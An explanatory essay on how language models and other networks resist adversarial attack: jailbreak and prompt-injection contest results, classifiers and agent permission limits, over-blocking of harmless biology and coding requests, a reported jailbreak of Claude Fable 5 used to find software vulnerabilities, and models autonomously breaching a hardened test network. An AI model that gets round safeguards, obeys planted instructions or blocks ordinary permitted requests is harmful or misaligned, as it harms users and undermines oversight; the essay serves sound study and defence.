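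A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all these measures. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December meant to correct this flaw. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. One of its five tests checks whether a model still refuses under common attacks. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, because the right answer is more debatable for other requests.

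Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, with whatever safeguards those include. It runs open-weight models without any separate safety software, since a person who downloads one can do the same. This is realistic, but it means the index compares complete commercial systems to open-weight models on their own.

### Does a bigger or more capable model resist better?

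Larger image classifiers are generally more robust, but the evidence that this holds for language models is mixed. In the 2025 contest, according to Gray Swan, attackers broke Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights in 5.89% of conversations and the newer Llama 3.3 with 70 billion in 6.49%. The larger model broke only slightly less often despite having nearly six times as many weights, though the two also differed in their training.

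A company's more capable models sometimes resist attacks better than its less capable ones. In the contest on hidden instructions, attackers succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. This pattern nearly disappears across companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

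UK AISI found that capability, as measured by the same science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models in the 2025 contest. The correlation in the later contest was about as weak, and with 13 models it could easily have been chance. Both teams concluded that robustness depends mostly on what developers do to achieve it. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret requests that a weaker monitoring program can't.

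### Does thinking time help?

Writing out a chain of thought could help a model detect that a request is harmful or that an instruction came from the wrong person, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Dziemian and colleagues ran a collection of successful attacks against Kimi K2 with and without thinking. The attacks worked 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without, a small improvement in one model. They had turned thinking off for most of the other models to make the contest fair.

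Arena found a much larger difference when it compared how runs began. Models complied in 26.9% of the runs they started by using a tool, but in only 2.1% of the runs they started by writing. A model that is about to refuse naturally begins with words, so this doesn't prove that pausing to write prevents harm. But acting first is clearly dangerous, because a model may refuse only after it has already taken an action. 凤凰网 reports that this happened in 29.5% of cases.

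Written reasoning can also help indirectly, because a second program can read it and block the answer. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* says Gleave was pessimistic about defences until recently, and mentions the rise of reasoning models in explaining what changed.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a language model on attacks that have worked against it, much as they train an image classifier on altered pictures. The organisers of the contest on hidden instructions made this easier by giving each participating company the successful attacks on its own models. Of the collected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This large improvement may not hold against new attacks, because the collected ones were designed for older models. KataGo's defences also looked good until someone trained a new attacker.

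In 2025 Milad Nasr and others used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the published defences they tested, including some whose designers had reported no successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite this result as a reason to keep renewing the tests. The contest included SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model that Meta had specially trained to ignore planted instructions. The open-weight models were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

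Once a model's weights are public, people can also easily undo what the developer achieved by training. UK AISI notes that basic methods can cheaply remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

### Protecting the system around the model

Most users of a commercial model reach it through the developer's servers, which may check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. These checks often use classifiers, smaller networks trained to recognise dangerous content. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 has such classifiers, as well as training in when to refuse, access controls and later analysis of usage. FAR.AI was therefore testing a whole system when it failed to break Claude Fable 5, and the result doesn't show how robust the network would be on its own.

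The extra layers help because an attacker has to get past them all with the same text. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that work independently of one another, including some that examine the model's reasoning or its internal activity. They argue that other developers could fix the weaknesses they found by copying methods already in use. UK AISI likewise credits much of the recent progress to additional layers.

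Account monitoring limits how many times an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of making the company close the account. Each attempt then has a 9.9% chance of ending in closure, so the chance of succeeding before losing the account is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. Without monitoring, a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. Attackers can open new accounts, as spammers do, but that takes time and money. Monitoring doesn't help when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

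The user is the victim of prompt injection, so closing their account doesn't help, but the surrounding system can limit what the agent can do. An agent that can read email but not make payments can't be tricked into sending money. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that prevent outside material from controlling an agent's actions, since some attacks needed only minimal changes to work on several families of models. Such limits also make an agent less useful, because many people want one that can both read an invoice and pay it.

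### The cost in harmless requests

A classifier that blocks more harmful requests usually blocks more harmless ones too. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of those but also 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would block about ten harmless requests for every harmful one.

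Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, when the US government imposed export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same things, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The model returned on 1 July.

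None of the four measures of robustness would have distinguished this jailbreak from one that gave an attacker an entirely new ability. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, based on how far the answers go beyond existing tools, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The company says it blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still obtains nothing dangerous. It also says that making any model completely immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

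The boundary was widest in biology, where Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms or laboratory results. The system passed them to a less capable model, so users still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that reduced these diversions by about 85%. The company had rewritten the rules that separate permitted from dangerous content and used them to produce new training data. A better classifier can therefore divert fewer harmless questions without simply letting more harmful ones through, although the published figure covers only the diversions, not how well the new version resists attack.

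Some requests remain ambiguous however good the classifier is. Researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and someone planning to misuse the pathogen might ask the same questions. In August the model still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic therefore gives verified life scientists access with looser safeguards, which relies on knowing who is asking instead of judging the words alone.

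## Does being easy to fool rule out general intelligence?

Image classifiers, Go programs, email filters and chatbots have all failed against people who set out to make them fail. Sceptics draw two conclusions from this, that such systems can't be generally intelligent and that people will always be able to beat them. The argument about intelligence has three premises:

1. General intelligence requires understanding.
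2. A system that understood what it was looking at would not mistake a school bus for an ostrich because of a change people can hardly see.
3. Neural networks make errors like this, and years of work have not stopped them.

Therefore neural networks are not generally intelligent.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describe this as a standard interpretation of adversarial examples. They quote Goodfellow and colleagues, who compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a convincing front with nothing behind it, and Marcus, who took the same failures as a sign that deep learning is superficial.

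Robust classifiers provably exist when the categories are far enough apart, so the errors that persist in present systems don't show that all networks must make them.

Whether general intelligence requires understanding depends on what "understanding" means. If it means an inner grasp that need not show in behaviour, then a definition based on reaching goals doesn't require it. If it means whatever allows someone to handle unfamiliar cases, general intelligence does require it, but understanding in this sense comes in degrees. The argument then depends on the claim that understanding prevents such errors, which researchers can test on people.

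### Pictures that also sway people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, after blurring each network's input roughly as the eye does. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 0.07 seconds each and asked, for example, whether the animal was a cat or a dog. As a control, they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph, so that it had almost no effect on networks.

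People made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with the controls. When they had to answer "cat" or "dog" for a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, they also chose the attack's target answer more often than chance.

These changes were large, at 32 brightness steps out of 255, or 40 when neither answer was right, but people with unlimited time generally still saw what was really in the picture. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, therefore tried smaller changes and let people look for as long as they liked. Each person saw two versions of one photograph, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" in one and "truck" in the other, and had to say which looked more like a cat. The table gives 95% confidence intervals. Its first row appears to come from the 2018 experiment.

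| Task | Largest change, out of 255 | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name what is in the picture | 32 | about 0.07 seconds | 4–9 percentage points more errors than with the controls |
| Choose the more cat-like of two cat pictures | 2–16 | unlimited | 3–5 points above chance |
| Choose between an altered picture and one with the changes mirrored | 2–16 | unlimited | 5–7 points above chance |
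| Choose between pictures altered towards different things | 2–16 | unlimited | 5–7 points above chance |

Chance is 50% in the last three rows. The last row is the most convincing. People chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed from "more like a cat" to "more like a truck", so they can't simply have been picking the more distorted one.

But the effect was far smaller in people than in networks. With changes of only two brightness steps, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. Even with changes of 16 steps, people made few errors when naming what was in a single picture. The experiments show that people are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns as networks, but normally still recognize a visible cat as a cat.

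Other studies disagree about how similarly people and machines interpret adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often guess what label a machine would give to an odd image, even one that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020) found only weak agreement between people and machines in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* The agreement fell almost to chance when they controlled for factors such as the experimenters' choice of images and answers, and they suggest that people had been guessing from superficial features such as colour. Most of these images were conspicuously odd, so the dispute doesn't directly affect the results with subtle changes.

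Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons why people are harder to fool than networks. People learn from much richer experience than a collection of photographs and use their vision for many purposes. They also see a scene as separate objects in three dimensions, and the visual cortex has many feedback connections, which common image classifiers lack. In earlier studies, networks became more robust when researchers gave them more data, several tasks or feedback connections. So at least part of the difference seems to come from how engineers build and train networks, which they can change.

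### Illusions and fraud

People make stranger errors than these even when no computer is involved. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. They still look unequal after someone has measured them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that nobody treats optical illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

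The illusion shows that understanding doesn't always prevent such errors, because a person can understand that the lines are equal and still see them as unequal. However, that person can also measure the lines and act on the result, while an image classifier has only its initial classification. A fairer comparison would be with a system that can check its own perceptions, as a language model with tools sometimes can.

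Fraud, especially phishing, is closer to the attacks on language models. The best phishing pages in the study by Draganovic and colleagues fooled even IT experts, although a careful reader could have found the evidence in the page's address. Bernard Madoff deceived banks and professional investors for years before he was arrested in 2008, but his case is a weaker parallel. Fraudsters often hide facts that the victim can't check, such as what is really in an account, so Madoff's investors may have reasoned sensibly from false statements.

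A more plausible, weaker premise is that understanding makes such errors rarer and easier to correct. At least in vision and Go, networks make these errors more often than people do, and the errors are harder to correct. But that supports only the conclusion that networks understand less, or less reliably, than people do in those areas.

### Attacks that nobody can make on a person

Comparisons with people are also unequal, because the usual attacks on image classifiers calculate gradients from the network's weights, and nobody has a comparable record of a person's synapses. Elsayed and colleagues therefore had to design their pictures to fool networks and hope that they would also fool people.

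They therefore left open two explanations of why people with unlimited time resisted. People may be fundamentally more robust than neural networks, perhaps because of the feedback connections in the brain. Or they may be just as vulnerable, but to different pictures that nobody knows how to find. Nobody has tested people against an attack designed with full knowledge of the brain it targets.

An opponent can also query a model as often as the developer allows, and in a new conversation the model usually has no record of earlier attempts. Con artists would succeed much more often if they could erase a victim's memory after each failure and try again.

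A trick can also succeed more widely against copies of a model than against people. A scam that works on 1% of people will deceive 10,000 out of a million, while a trick that reliably works on one copy of a model will work on all million copies in the same circumstances. This makes flaws in a widely used model more dangerous, but it has no bearing on how intelligent each copy is, since a million identical copies of a clever person would also share that person's blind spots.

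Learning from mistakes is more relevant to intelligence than being hard to fool. Someone who has lost money to a scam will usually recognise it next time, and perhaps similar scams too. A program with fixed weights and no memory of past games can keep losing in the same way. Developers can retrain it, but KataGo had to learn to resist new kinds of ring more or less separately, while a novice who understands one kind can stop them all. This difference would remain even if attackers had no special access, so it is better evidence for the sceptics than the fact that networks can be fooled.

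### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like Legg and Hutter, define general intelligence by how wide a range of goals and environments a system can handle. They reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale, which they think the sceptical argument assumes. On such a scale, a system that fails at something any child can do must rank below a child.

There is no neutral way to weigh these abilities against one another. Suppose a person scores 95 at recognising altered photographs and 5 at proving theorems, and a machine scores 40 and 90. With equal weights, the machine wins 65 to 50, but if recognising altered photographs counts for 80% of the total, the person wins 77 to 50.

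Building on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, they call AI a *strange intelligence*. They expect it to be superhuman in some areas and poor in others, and sometimes to mix brilliant insights with surprising errors in the same area. Human abilities are also uneven, but we are used to the pattern. People learn languages easily, have tiny working memories, and cannot survive unaided in the deep sea. Evolution produced flight several times with different kinds of wing, each of which works badly in different conditions. Similarly, we should expect a network that classifies pictures by a different method from ours to fail on different pictures.

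A bizarre error therefore does not, on its own, show that a system lacks general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same rule to successes, so a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has the wide range of abilities that people with such a score usually have. Results from 2026 fit their description well. GPT-6.2 Astra completed every game in ARC-AGI-3 with one harness but did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task.

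They go too far, though, in saying that fooled classifiers are "responding reasonably, but using an alien reasoning process". They rely on the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, but some adversarial examples contain none of the useful patterns the experiment revealed. KataGo's misjudgement of rings also seems to be a plain mistake, since it was making the same judgement a human player makes and got it wrong.

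If every failure could be explained away as strangeness, we could never find out that a system was not generally intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem by making generality depend on the range of goals and environments, so enough failures of different kinds would show that the range is narrow. An adversarial test is useful evidence if it shows how far a weakness extends. Ten failures in unrelated tasks are better evidence of this than a thousand altered photographs that exploit the same weakness.

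### Opponents are part of the environment

A sceptic can use this definition to argue that being easy to fool counts against general intelligence. If general intelligence means reaching goals in a wide range of environments, some of those environments contain opponents. Buying a house, running a company and reading the post all involve people who may gain by deception. An agent that pays any invoice containing the right hidden text is bad at managing money, however well it does when everyone is honest. Robustness is therefore part of competence, and average performance on ordinary inputs doesn't measure it.

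This argument seems right, and it is better than the one about understanding. It implies that brittleness counts against a system's generality in proportion to how many goals it affects. Deception matters a great deal for a negotiator or a guard, but little for a mathematician's assistant whose proofs are checked in Lean.

Competent people can be fooled, so competence against opponents doesn't require being impossible to fool. A fair standard would compare how often people and machines fail at the same job, against opponents with the same access and the same number of attempts. The phishing and image studies each cover a small part of this comparison. Even if the failure rates were equal, an employer might prefer the person, because one trick could defeat every copy of the machine on the same day.

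### Could people always find a way to win?

People could exploit a flaw to defeat a hostile or uncontrolled AI system only if someone found it in time and was in a position to use it. Some people take comfort from the fact that an amateur can exploit a flaw in even a superhuman Go program, and think that perhaps people could always defeat a dangerous AI system in the same way. But the known exploits worked under favourable conditions, which might not hold elsewhere.

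| Condition | Example | Would it hold against a system acting on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| The target does not change while the attacker practises | KataGo's weights were frozen | Often, unless someone updates the system or it learns during the conflict |
| The attacker can practise on the target or a close copy | Researchers attacked Magika using its published weights | Yes if the weights are public, partly if the public can use the model, and probably not if it is secret |
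| Failed attempts cost little | Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to break agents | Not if a failure alerts the system or does lasting harm |
| The system must deal with whatever the attacker presents | KataGo had to answer every move | Not if it can ignore people or choose when to act |
| The attacker has a lot of computing power | Training the ring attacker would have taken one chip six years | Perhaps, but then people depend on other machines |

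Two facts favour the optimists. People can use an exploit without a computer once they have learned it, as Pelrine did, and an exploit prepared in advance should work on every copy of the same model. A group that studied a copy of a dangerous system for months might therefore have a real advantage. But people facing an unfamiliar system would have no such preparation, so "always" is much too strong.

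### A hardened network with nobody on guard

A system with known flaws can still do well against defences that people have built. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a December 2026 test in which two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

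The institute built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network had separate sections for office work, management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its machines. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to obtain the scrambled form of the research administrator's password. The designers had not planted a way in, so the models formed hypotheses about the software, ran experiments and built their own tools.

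Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate were below 78%, 12 straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the five hours in the headline were not typical. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier, weakly defended network, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

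The result has important limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a router setting let them reach internal services more easily than intended. One Windows security feature was off, and the software lacked recent updates. The network was small and had no real users. Most importantly for the question of human advantage, no person or AI system was responding to the attack. A security team might have noticed the intrusion and disconnected the affected machines. It might even have used prompt injection as a defence, by hiding instructions in files for the intruder to read.

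The test shows that a model can defeat strong defences even if it is easy to fool in some ways. A company that doesn't know it is under attack can't defend itself with a jailbreak that works on GPT-6.2 Astra. The test doesn't show that people would lose to these models in a live contest.

People's own weaknesses matter too. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in most cases where models reached real companies' systems during tests in the summer of 2026, they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Martin also reports that Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, so attacks will probably increase. By September, software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.
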